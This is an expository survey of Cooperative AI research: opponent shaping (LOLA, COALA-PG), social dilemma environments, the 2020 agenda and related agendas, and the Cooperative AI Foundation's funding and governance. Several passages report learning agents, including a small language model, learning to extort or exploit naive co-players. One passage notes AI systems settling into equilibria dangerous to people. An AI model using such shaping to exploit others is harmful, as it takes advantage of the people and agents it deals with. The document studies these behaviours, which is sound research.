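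Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two longer games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch with none left never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another, which takes 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other agent's. Because rewards arrive at different times, the researchers calculated the inequity penalties at every step from a running total in which older rewards gradually lose weight. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

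Ordinary learners failed in both games. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned a high total reward, with two of the five regularly cleaning. Envy didn't help there, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to prevent over-picking, because it fined the agents that took too much. The penalties worked partly because they came right after an agent took too much, long before the apples ran out. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties.

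Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that both solutions have drawbacks. The envious agent protected the apples in Harvest, but fines consumed a huge part of the group's reward. Guilty agents avoided that waste in Cleanup, but they had to make up most of the group because selfish agents could easily exploit them. Being easy to exploit also matters for adoption. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online curriculum, makes the point that most people and companies would choose an assistant that protects their own interests over one that always puts the common good first.

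### Partners the agents have not met

Agents that learn together can also come to depend on one another's habits, so that their cooperation breaks down when a stranger joins. Researchers test for this with Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent environments that includes Cleanup. According to *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Melting Pot's protocol measures how well agents generalise to new social partners. A high reward among strangers is better evidence of a general ability to cooperate than a high reward during training, which may mean only that the agents have adapted to one another. However, that evidence covers only the kinds of stranger that the designers included. The suite later became the basis of a contest.

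Guo and colleagues point out that training agents in such environments takes a lot of computing power. They wrote faster versions of several sequential social dilemmas and checked each one with a Schelling diagram, which plots what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators rises. Hughes and colleagues had drawn the same kind of diagram for their two games, and for Cleanup they forced some agents to free-ride by removing those agents' ability to clean.

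The diagrams partly resolve the objection about the choice of environment, because researchers can use them to confirm that an environment is a dilemma before using it. But they don't show whether cooperation or defection is harder to learn, which was the difference between Gathering and Wolfpack. Testing agents in many environments is a better protection, because a method then has to work both where cooperation is easier to learn than defection and where it is harder.

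### Learning that anticipates learning

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule and kept the rewards the same. In their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other agent will learn. Researchers now call this opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine how the two agents behave, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected total rewards. For simplicity, suppose that each agent has a single parameter. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats θ₂ as fixed and takes a step of size δ:

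θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive step of size η, and tries to increase the reward it will get after that step. This adds a term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The final factor is how θ₁ affects the direction of the other agent's learning. The factor before it is how the other agent's parameter affects the first agent's reward. The first agent uses their product to change its own behaviour so that the other agent learns something useful to the first.

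In the single-round dilemma the added term is zero, because the other player's gradient is −0.5 whatever the first player does. The first player therefore cannot influence what the other learns.

The term becomes useful when players can respond to earlier moves. Suppose that the first player cooperates with probability *a* if the other has just cooperated and *b* if it has just defected, while the other cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Over a long game, the other player's average payoff is

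−0.5*q* + 1.5[*aq* + *b*(1 − *q*)],

and its gradient with respect to *q* is −0.5 + 1.5(*a* − *b*). It therefore learns to cooperate if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one third. A naive first player would lower both *a* and *b*, because cooperation always costs it something. The LOLA term pushes *a* up and *b* down, towards tit for tat. If *a*, *b* and *q* all start at one half, *a* rises whenever η is greater than one ninth.

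Oesterheld's grounded FairBot gives its opponent the same incentive. When the opponent's probability of cooperating rises, FairBot's rises 1 − *e* times as much. This factor is more than one third when *e* is below two thirds, which is also the limit below which his program equilibrium holds.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the −2 they would get by always defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit for tat with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive learners. In these runs, the agents could calculate their gradients exactly. When they had to estimate them from sample games,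 LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and played tit for tat with a probability of 66.4 per cent.

A separate comparison put the two kinds of learner against each other:

| First learner | Second learner | First's payoff per round | Second's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A learner does better by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever rule the other agent uses. Foerster and colleagues tried a more elaborate version that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, this version did slightly worse than plain LOLA, which suggests that developers would have no reason to add more layers of assumptions about how the opponent learns. The researchers did not rule out other ways of exploiting LOLA agents, such as a gradient-free search over strategies.

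### What a LOLA agent has to know

To calculate the added term, a LOLA agent must know the other agent's parameters and how the other's reward depends on both agents' behaviour. It also assumes that the other agent learns by a particular rule. This requires a lot of transparency, comparable to exchanging source code in program equilibrium, and competitors would rarely agree to it.

Foerster and colleagues therefore tested agents that had to estimate each other's parameters by watching each other play. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent each earn a point for any coin they pick up, but an agent loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners picked up coins of either colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters learned to take their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters, this fell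 to about 60 per cent, and the results were less stable.

The assumption about the learning rule causes problems even when the parameters are available. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (Willi et al., 2022) calls this "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA agents can therefore move away from stable outcomes they have already reached. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher et al., 2018) restored a term that Foerster and colleagues had dropped from the gradient, and found that it was key to making the method stable. The resulting method blends LOLA with a steadier rule called look-ahead, according to the survey of earlier methods in *LOQA* (2024). *COLA* addressed the inconsistent assumption itself.

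### Shaping as extortion

An agent that can influence what others learn can use that influence for its own benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum gives the example of two friends who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather go with the other than alone. If the Stravinsky lover never chooses Bach, a friend who learns from rewards is never rewarded for choosing Bach, and so learns to choose Stravinsky. The two end up going together, but always to the concert the Stravinsky lover prefers.

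In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding strategy is extortion, which Press and Dyson described in 2012. The extorter cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, and keeps the larger share. In the example above, if *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, the other player's gradient is 0.25, so that player learns to always cooperate. The extorter cooperates in half the rounds and averages 1.25, while the other player averages 0.25. Under tit for tat, each would get 1.

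Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that agents learn to extort naive learners if they take others' learning into account. When two such agents played each other, their attempts at extortion led them to cooperate, because each agent's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more.

Agents learned to cooperate in groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents, but groups of learning-aware agents alone could not escape mutual defection. Training with naive learners, an agent learns that its behaviour changes what others do later, which gives it a reason to stop defecting. Other learning-aware agents resist extortion, which gives the agent a reason to offer fairer terms. Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's current parameters. If it imagines only a few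 learning steps, both influences apply and it cooperates. If it imagines many, the imagined learner drifts too far from the real opponent, and each agent tries to extort the other.

Their own method, COALA-PG, needs neither the other agent's parameters nor its learning rule. The agent's memory covers many games in a row, so it can observe how a naive opponent's play changes from game to game. It updates its own parameters only after the whole series. Earlier versions of this idea struggled because naive learners usually update after a large batch of games played in parallel, so a single move has only a tiny effect on what they learn. COALA-PG adds up these tiny effects over the whole batch. When the researchers trained the same kind of network with an earlier method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping, the whole group ended up defecting.

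They also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup, adapted from Melting Pot, in which agents can briefly freeze each other. Learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more fairly between themselves, froze each other less often and earned more than agents that used earlier methods. They still took advantage of naive partners, who did more of the cleaning, but those partners earned more with them than with agents trained by the earlier methods. A naive learner also did better against a LOLA agent in Foerster and colleagues' experiment, where it got −1.54, compared with −1.99 against another naive learner.

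These results are the best reply to the worry about exploitation. Shaping can leave its target better off than mutual defection would, and it can produce fair cooperation once both sides can do it. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that shaping could in theory make other agents cooperate even if nobody controls their design or objectives. But beating mutual defection is a low standard, and the results give little evidence about cases where only one side can shape the other. For example, a company with much more computing power than its customers could keep the larger share of the gains indefinitely.

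### Language models and in-context learning

The experiments so far used small networks that researchers built for the purpose. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) carried out what they describe as the first study of opponent shaping with language models, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and had it choose each move by writing a single letter. An ordinary learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt included a running count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, which was its only information about how the opponent was changing.

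Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A shaper could steer its opponent into outcomes the shaper could exploit, in this game and in two others with conflicting interests. The same method improved the result for both players in the Stag Hunt and a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that language models can shape others and be shaped by them, though they tested only one small model, in games where each player chooses between two moves.

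Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that agents need no special mechanism for shaping. Training slowly changes the weights of an agent's network. Within a single game, the trained network also adapts to what it has seen so far without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. An agent that adapts quickly within a game can serve as the naive learner, and slow training can teach other agents to exploit it.

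Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they were facing. The games lasted 100 rounds. A known final round gives perfectly rational players a reason to defect throughout, but Weis and colleagues judged that networks this small would behave as if the game had no end. Over ten runs, the agents converged to cooperation with each other under both learning algorithms tested.

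Weis and colleagues then traced how this happened. An agent that trained only against the simple opponents learned to identify each one during play and adopt the best response to it. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. Two such extorters, trained against each other, moved towards cooperation, but some pairs trained with the more standard of the two algorithms later returned to defection.

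The work is also relevant to the objection that learned cooperation breaks down easily with new partners. Agents needed varied training partners to learn to cooperate, since those that trained only against other learners ended up defecting. This is encouraging for developers, who already train language models on very varied material. But the simple opponents all came from one narrow family, and Weis and colleagues measured cooperation only between agents that had trained in the same pool, so their results don't show how such agents would treat a learner from another laboratory.

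In a further test, Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game who they were facing. An agent received the five probabilities of a fixed opponent, or a marker if the opponent was another learner. The agents no longer had to work out who their opponent was, and they ended up in mutual defection. In open-source game theory, by contrast, knowing more about the other player makes cooperation possible. The two findings are compatible because the marker identified the other player as a learner without revealing its strategy, so the agents could not tell whether it would return their cooperation.

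## The 2020 agenda: one field defined by the problem of cooperation

Open-source game theorists and researchers who train agents each have a preferred method. Dafoe and colleagues instead defined Cooperative AI by its problem, so the field includes any AI research that helps solve problems of cooperation, whatever its method. They expected contributions from multi-agent systems, game theory, natural language processing, human-machine interaction, and the design of social platforms.

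Dafoe and colleagues argue that Cooperative AI is more than a new label for several old fields, because a field is more than a set of topics. They compare the label objection to calling biology applied chemistry, which tells us little. They are betting on the value of conversations that were not taking place, in their view partly because the research communities lacked a common goal and anyone who deliberately brought them together. The name "Cooperative AI" is part of that bet because it states the purpose of the research, while "game theory" and "multi-agent AI" describe an approach or a subject.

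Defined this way, the field includes even translation software, because it helps people who speak different languages work together. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the term could acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" unless researchers keep its scope precise. Their definition specifies the goal precisely but leaves the means open, so it covers both FairBot and Cleanup. But it doesn't set research priorities, and the problems the agenda sets out and the work it cites are better evidence than the definition of how much each line of research contributed.

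### From workshop statement to agenda

Dafoe and colleagues wrote the first draft of the agenda in August 2019. From 4 June 2020, some of them circulated a short statement to possible co-organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. They published the statement on 1 September, and the full agenda followed on 15 December.

The statement invites the field of AI, "and particularly machine learning", to work on cooperation, and asks how advances in machine learning could help, while the agenda addresses AI as a whole. The statement also names four capabilities that cooperation requires, the last of which is devising and negotiating "suitable bargains and institutions". The agenda's fourth capability is institutions alone, with a paragraph on bargaining within it. The statement lists reinforcement learning, game theory, mechanism design and interpretability among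 the fields the work would draw on, but does not list decision theory.

The authors describe themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" the achievements of deep learning and reinforcement learning, and say that people who build social tools would see the problem differently.

Dafoe and colleagues also thought that their own community had studied the wrong games. Its best-known multi-agent successes were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the citation count described earlier, work on pure conflict received 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, against 4 per cent in other multi-agent papers. Dafoe and colleagues call their keyword categories a rough proxy. Most of the citations in both groups went to other work, so the count shows a difference in emphasis between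 fields but doesn't show that machine learning researchers ignored cooperation.

Games of pure conflict are rare among possible games. If two players each have two moves and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the three a reason to cooperate, even if only against the third. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers favoured two-player conflict because it is mathematically convenient. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the equilibrium efficiently, and a player's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent.

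This is a good argument for training agents in mixed-motive games, but it is not relevant to the gap between the two lines of research, because both already studied such games. A laboratory could follow the advice by switching from Go to Cleanup without using any theorem about programs that read each other's source code.

### Four capabilities

Most of the agenda is about four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues use small games to show why each is needed.

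The agenda illustrates understanding with an example of two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row chooses D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row believes that Column will choose C with probability *s*, Row expects a payoff of *s* − 0.1(1 − *s*) from C and 1 − *s* from D. C is better only if *s* is above 11/21, or about 52 per cent. If Row doesn't know Column's preferences, Row might guess a lower probability and choose D. Row would then get 0 and Column 0.5, when both could have had 1. Row only needs to learn Column's preferences to predict that Column will choose C.

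In the Stag Hunt, players who know the payoffs can still fail to coordinate, because hunting stag and hunting hare are both equilibria. Communication can help. A hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting stag, so the announcement is credible. Communication is less useful in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver can announce that he will go straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard.

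Commitment can decide the outcome of Chicken. In the agenda's version of the game, both drivers get 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, he gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Once one driver has visibly committed to going straight, the other swerves, because he gets 0.5 for swerving and 0 for going straight.

The Prisoner's Dilemma requires a more complicated commitment. If Row binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, Column still earns 1.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. Row must instead make a conditional commitment, which binds it to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

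Institutions are the rules, norms and conventions that shape a game or help players settle on one of its equilibria. They can link one game to later ones, punish defectors, or change the payoffs. The agenda reports the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that changing the game in this way is harder and more important than playing a given game well.

Both lines of research fit this scheme. Dafoe and colleagues define understanding broadly enough to include an agent that has merely adapted to others through trial and error, as a trained network does. Their definition also covers, at the other extreme, agents that reason about many possible strategies and discover new ways to cooperate, and a program that looks for proofs about its opponent would belong with these.

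### Alignment and cooperation between principals

Alignment research aims to give an AI system the preferences its human principal intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "vertical" problem because the human's wishes take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that should all count.

Self-driving cars show why solving the vertical problem leaves the horizontal one open. Suppose car A needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and car B would make room only if A doesn't stay in B's lane. The cars may fail to agree to this even if each does exactly what its owner wants, because A can't make a promise that B can trust.

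For this reason, Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given and leave most alignment work outside the field. They argue that alignment researchers give too little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment. This division makes the subject manageable, but it separates questions that overlap when one property of a system, such as code that others can check, would help both its owner and its rivals.

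### Where the source-code line enters

Dafoe and colleagues mention superrationality and program equilibrium in only one sentence of the agenda, calling them "more radically cooperative solution concepts" that require even greater mutual understanding than a Nash equilibrium does. They define neither concept and report no results about them, so a reader from reinforcement learning would not find out that two programs can provably cooperate in a single round.

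For program equilibrium, the sentence cites Tennenholtz, Barasz and colleagues, Critch's journal article on the bounded version of Löb's theorem, and a 2009 doctoral thesis by Craig Gentry. The first three are the right works to cite and show that Dafoe and colleagues knew this line of research up to 2019. Gentry's thesis is about fully homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. Dafoe and colleagues cite it correctly in a later passage on privacy, so citing it for program equilibrium was probably a mistake.

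The paper has a few other links to source-code game theory. Critch appears in the acknowledgments, and a footnote refers to an agenda that he wrote with David Krueger. Tennenholtz's paper appears a second time as an example of delegating decisions to a trusted third party. That description fits his set-up, in which a computer runs both programs, but omits that each program can read the other. *A commitment folk theorem*, by Kalai and co-authors, appears in a long list of works on commitment devices.

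The omission matters most in the discussion of conditional commitment, because FairBot is a conditional commitment written as a program. Dafoe and colleagues say that one party acting alone will usually find such a commitment hard to construct, since it has to bind itself to a complex pattern of behaviour. They discuss four kinds of device that could help:

- A reputation that a player would lose by breaking a promise.
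- A social planner or other authority to which players delegate their decisions.
- Contracts, including "smart contracts" that software carries out automatically.
- Trusted hardware, such as tamper-proof recorders in cars.

All four depend on something outside the agent. The agenda does not cover commitments made through an agent's own code, which others can inspect.

That case raises a problem that the agenda's solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma avoids by having one player commit and the other respond. When both players promise to cooperate if and only if the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect, so the promises alone don't determine what happens. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, and Oesterheld's grounded version reaches mutual cooperation by sometimes cooperating without checking the other player.

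Dafoe and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise to award their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states make the same promise. The states avoid circularity because each promise depends on whether other states have signed, which anyone can check before the election. Programs that act simultaneously have no signatures to check, so each must work out from the other's code what the other will do.

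Still, one sentence is not unusual in an agenda that cites hundreds of works from many disciplines. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, probably the closest counterpart to program equilibrium in the training literature, gets even less. Dafoe and colleagues cite it, without naming it, in a list of methods that could help agents learn to teach. But multi-agent reinforcement learning as a whole has a much larger place in the agenda than source-code game theory does. Dafoe and colleagues review the field's progress, suggest environments for it, and return to it when they discuss communication and norms.

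### Clifton's agenda

Two other agendas from the same period gave more space to source-code game theory. One was the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, by Jesse Clifton. Like the DeepMind-led agenda, it draws on machine learning and game theory, but it also uses decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence. It first appeared under the Effective Altruism Foundation's name, before the center took its present name.

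The two agendas have a similar starting point in political science. Dafoe and colleagues cite the argument that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or can't make credible commitments. Clifton illustrates the commitment problem with a case from the study of war. A state that expects to grow stronger may be unable to convince its rival that it will keep a peace settlement later. The rival may then prefer to fight now, while it is still relatively strong, even if neither side is hiding information.

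Clifton connects this problem to trained agents through a general framework for social dilemmas. The parties agree on a measure of joint welfare, then find the pair of policies that maximises it. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Each agent follows its policy from this pair and uses a "switching rule" to decide whether the other agent has defected. If so, it switches to a policy that punishes the other agent.

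In the cap-trading game, the payoffs sum to 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so in the cooperative pair both players cooperate. The simplest switching rule is to watch the other player's moves. An agent that can't see them could track its own average reward and switch if it falls more than some margin below what cooperation should yield.

The margin affects which defections the agent can detect. Suppose that cooperation yields 1 per round, the margin is 0.1, and the other player defects for the first time in round *t*. The agent's average reward is then 1 − 1.5/*t*, which is below 0.9 only if *t* is less than 15, so the agent would respond to a single defection in round 14 but miss one in round 15. A smaller margin would catch later defections, but where rewards vary by chance, it would also lead the agent to punish partners for bad luck.

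The harshest punishment is to defect forever. If both agents can see everything relevant and each threatens to punish defection this way, neither gains by defecting. Clifton considers the threat very dangerous because one mistake would end cooperation permanently, and suggests training agents to use more forgiving punishments that resemble tit for tat.

Open-source game theory bears on what evidence the switching rule can use, because an agent that can inspect the other's code or parameters may not need to wait for a defection. Clifton therefore treats Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness as learning under transparency and groups it with open-source game theory, whereas Dafoe and colleagues classify it as teaching. He asks how agents could verify the relevant parts of each other's workings in practice, and how much of the benefit would remain if they could verify only some of them. He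 also asks how two agents should deal with each other when only one has an accurate model of the world. In the DeepMind-led agenda, Dafoe and colleagues call for better commitment devices in general, but they don't ask these questions about agents that can partly inspect each other.

Clifton also asks which decision theory a trained agent follows in effect, even if nobody programmed one. Suppose a simple learner plays the single-round game many times and tracks its average reward for each of its two moves. If the other player tends to match its move, the averages approach the payoffs that an evidential decision theorist would expect, so the learner comes to cooperate when the moves match more than two thirds of the time. The gradient learners described earlier treated the two players' choices as independent and learned to defect.

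Small details of training could therefore determine how an agent treats a copy of itself. Clifton cites a result by Oesterheld that when an agent tries to maximise an overseer's approval, its decision theory depends on how both of them calculate the expected value of an action. For agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, a designer may be able to choose the decision theory directly. Clifton asks whether any such choice leads to cooperation across a wide range of environments.

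To answer these questions, a theorist has to say what the candidate decision theories recommend, and someone who trains agents has to find out which recommendation agents trained with a given method follow. In that respect, Clifton's agenda joined the two lines of research more closely than the DeepMind-led one did. But Clifton proposed this work in the agenda without carrying it out, and acknowledged that there was not yet a general, scalable and principled way to achieve cooperation between deep reinforcement learners.

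### ARCHES

The agenda in the footnote is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020). It is dated 11 June 2020, a week after the workshop statement began to circulate. Critch was by then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Krueger at the Montreal institute Mila. They examine 29 research directions for their potential to reduce the risk that AI leads to human extinction.

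"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" groups its research directions by the number of human stakeholders delegating tasks and the number of AI systems receiving them. The simplest case has one stakeholder and one system, and the most complicated has many of both. For each case, the paper covers how people can understand, instruct and control the systems.

Direction 12 concerns models of open-source equilibria, the stable outcomes of games between players who can read each other's code. Critch and Krueger list it under the control of one system by one stakeholder. Dafoe and colleagues would call this a vertical problem, although work on program equilibrium began with games between rivals. The placement suggests that the same theory could help with both alignment and cooperation.

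Direction 29, on "human-compatible equilibria", concerns settings with many stakeholders and many AI systems. A group of AI systems might settle into a stable pattern of behaviour that works well for them but is dangerous for people. Dafoe and colleagues also recognise that cooperation can harm those it excludes, but they measure success mainly by the joint welfare of the participants. Critch and Krueger start from human survival and ask which research could protect it.

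They also discuss the possible harmful side effects of each direction. The DeepMind-led agenda has a chapter on the downsides of cooperative capabilities as a whole, rather than of each proposal.

ARCHES is weaker evidence of a connection between the two lines of research than Clifton's agenda. Critch and Krueger deliberately chose their directions from very different areas of AI and declined to rank them, so listing two topics together did not require combining them. It is also unsurprising that an agenda Critch helped write includes open-source equilibria.

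The references between the three agendas mostly go one way. The Center on Long-Term Risk pointed its readers to ARCHES and the DeepMind-led agenda as examples of work on cooperation done for reasons other than reducing s-risks. Dafoe and colleagues cite ARCHES but nothing by Clifton or Oesterheld, although Clifton's agenda was out long before they finished theirs.

### How much room was left for decision theory

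Dafoe and colleagues took agents' preferences as given and favoured tasks that agents can learn. These choices could explain why decision theory has such a small place in their agenda.

The first choice excludes very little decision theory. Decision theorists also take an agent's preferences as given and ask what it should do, and the theorems on program equilibrium hold the payoffs fixed. Some of the training research fits this choice less well. Hughes and colleagues, for example, made agents cooperate by adding guilt and envy to their rewards. They could reply that a reward is only a training tool, and that the preferences to respect are those of the people the agents serve.

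The preference for learnable tasks had more effect. Dafoe and colleagues want environments in which cooperative skills are necessary for success, hard to acquire, learnable and measurable. A proof that two FairBots cooperate needs no environment and produces no score that a later method could improve on. Researchers looking to the agenda for a next project would find many suggestions for training agents and none for extending the theorems.

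Decision theory can still provide tasks for agents to learn. A researcher could pair agents with copies of themselves, vary how closely the copies' choices match, and measure when the agents cooperate. This could answer Clifton's question about which decision theory a training method produces. It couldn't show which theory is correct, because causal decision theorists accept that cooperating copies earn more and still recommend defection. Judging the theories by reward already favours one side of that dispute.

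"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also makes a good argument for theory, though it does not apply the argument to program equilibrium. It points out that cooperation is easier to sustain than to start. Agents that already cooperate can learn from experience that cooperation benefits them, while agents that have never cooperated must imagine the better outcome or stumble on it. The paper concludes that starting to cooperate may often require "a deeper and more theoretical form of understanding". Two designers who submit FairBots have that kind of understanding, since they can reach mutual cooperation without any history of play.

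The scope of the 2020 agenda therefore left room for decision theory, but its list of problems gave researchers little reason to work on it. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2024) later set out a more theoretical agenda. It proposes developing a game theory of highly advanced AI agents because these agents differ in some ways from the players that game theorists have traditionally studied.

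*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) has 44 authors, including researchers from both sides. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who helped write the 2020 agenda, are listed with Clifton, Oesterheld and Conitzer. Co-authors on a paper this large may not have worked closely together, but the list does include the two researchers whose work was missing from the 2020 references.

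## The Cooperative AI Foundation: its money, its trustees and its grants

Dafoe and colleagues thought nobody was deliberately bringing together the research communities they wanted to connect. Less than five months after they published their agenda, the new Cooperative AI Foundation had 15 million dollars for that work. Dafoe and his co-authors announced the foundation on 4 May 2021 in a *Nature* commentary, which the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* (2025) lists as *Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground*.

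On its launch page, the Cooperative AI Foundation promised to support research on "cooperative intelligence" across several communities within AI and computer science, and in neighbouring disciplines. On its later website, it describes cooperative intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that researchers still have to define those skills fully. Like the agenda, the foundation set a goal but not a method, so the people who run it have wide discretion over which research to fund.

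### One funder under three names

The 15 million dollars came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019 that aims to improve the quality of life of future generations. It changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later to Macroscopic Ventures. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), the funder had about 200 million dollars in July 2022, and the fields it supported included AI, game theory, decision theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. So it was already interested in decision theory, which had only a small place in the 2020 agenda.

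The Charity Commission for England and Wales registered the foundation on 12 December 2022. In 2023, 99 per cent of its income still came from one source, a £1,948,409 instalment of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists a four-year commitment of 11.4 million dollars from Macroscopic Ventures, which is probably the same commitment in another currency.

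From 2022 to 2024, the foundation received about £6.8 million and spent about £4.2 million. Its grant spending fell from £1.81 million in 2023 to £1.03 million in 2024, although it ended 2024 with £2.7 million in reserve.

### The trustees

The launch page named five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. Hadfield is a professor of government and policy who also works in computer science, and Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic. The same five still led the charity at the end of 2023.

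Amodei resigned from the board on 1 March 2025. On 15 May, Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, became a trustee. On 6 June, Donnelly resigned and Jesse Clifton joined. In October, Norman and Hammond (2025), in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, announced that Graepel, one of the agenda's authors, had joined. He had recently returned to Google DeepMind, where he had earlier contributed to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would be the foundation's first chief executive and was to start in October.

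A committee that includes outside advisers recommends grants, and the trustees make the final decision on the larger ones. The threshold was £200,000 in the report for 2023 and £50,000 in the report for 2024. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, the median grant up to that point is close to £150,000. Under the lower threshold, a grant of that size needs the trustees' approval.

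By late 2025, five of the agenda's eight authors had a role at the foundation. Dafoe and Graepel were trustees, and Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson were advisers. The other advisers were Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster, Natasha Jaques and Noam Brown of OpenAI. Two of the six trustees and three of the seven advisers worked at Google DeepMind. One of those advisers, Jaques, also taught at the University of Washington. DeepMind's researchers therefore had considerable influence on the foundation, although its money came from elsewhere.

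Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques have also received grants from the foundation. Its rules allow this, and it relies on external reviewers to assess applications from its advisers. The three probably received their grants before they took up formal roles, since the grants date from 2021 and 2023 and the foundation planned to appoint official advisers in 2024. Even so, some of the people who advise on the field's priorities also receive the foundation's money, as can easily happen in a small field.

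### Links with the Center on Long-Term Risk and MIRI

The EA Forum's entry on the funder lists the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for 2021 as further reading, but mentions no legal or financial tie between the two organisations. However, Clifton, who wrote the center's research agenda, later became a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) also lists a new grant of £74,344 for Mia Taylor at the Center on Long-Term Risk, who is investigating how AI models come to have goals such as spite. These links suggest shared interests but don't show that the center controls the funder or the foundation.

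Clifton's seat on the board is relevant because his agenda had connected the two lines of research more closely than the DeepMind-led agenda had. Dafoe and colleagues did not cite Clifton's agenda, but he now decides on the larger grants with two of them. He joined the board too late to have influenced most of the grants described below.

MIRI appears to have had no formal part in the foundation. It received none of the seventeen grants that the foundation had described by July 2025, no trustee or adviser represents it, and the audited accounts for 2024 do not mention it. The foundation's support for work related to program equilibrium went to Conitzer, a university professor. Much of the earlier work on open-source game theory was also done outside MIRI.

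### The first two grants

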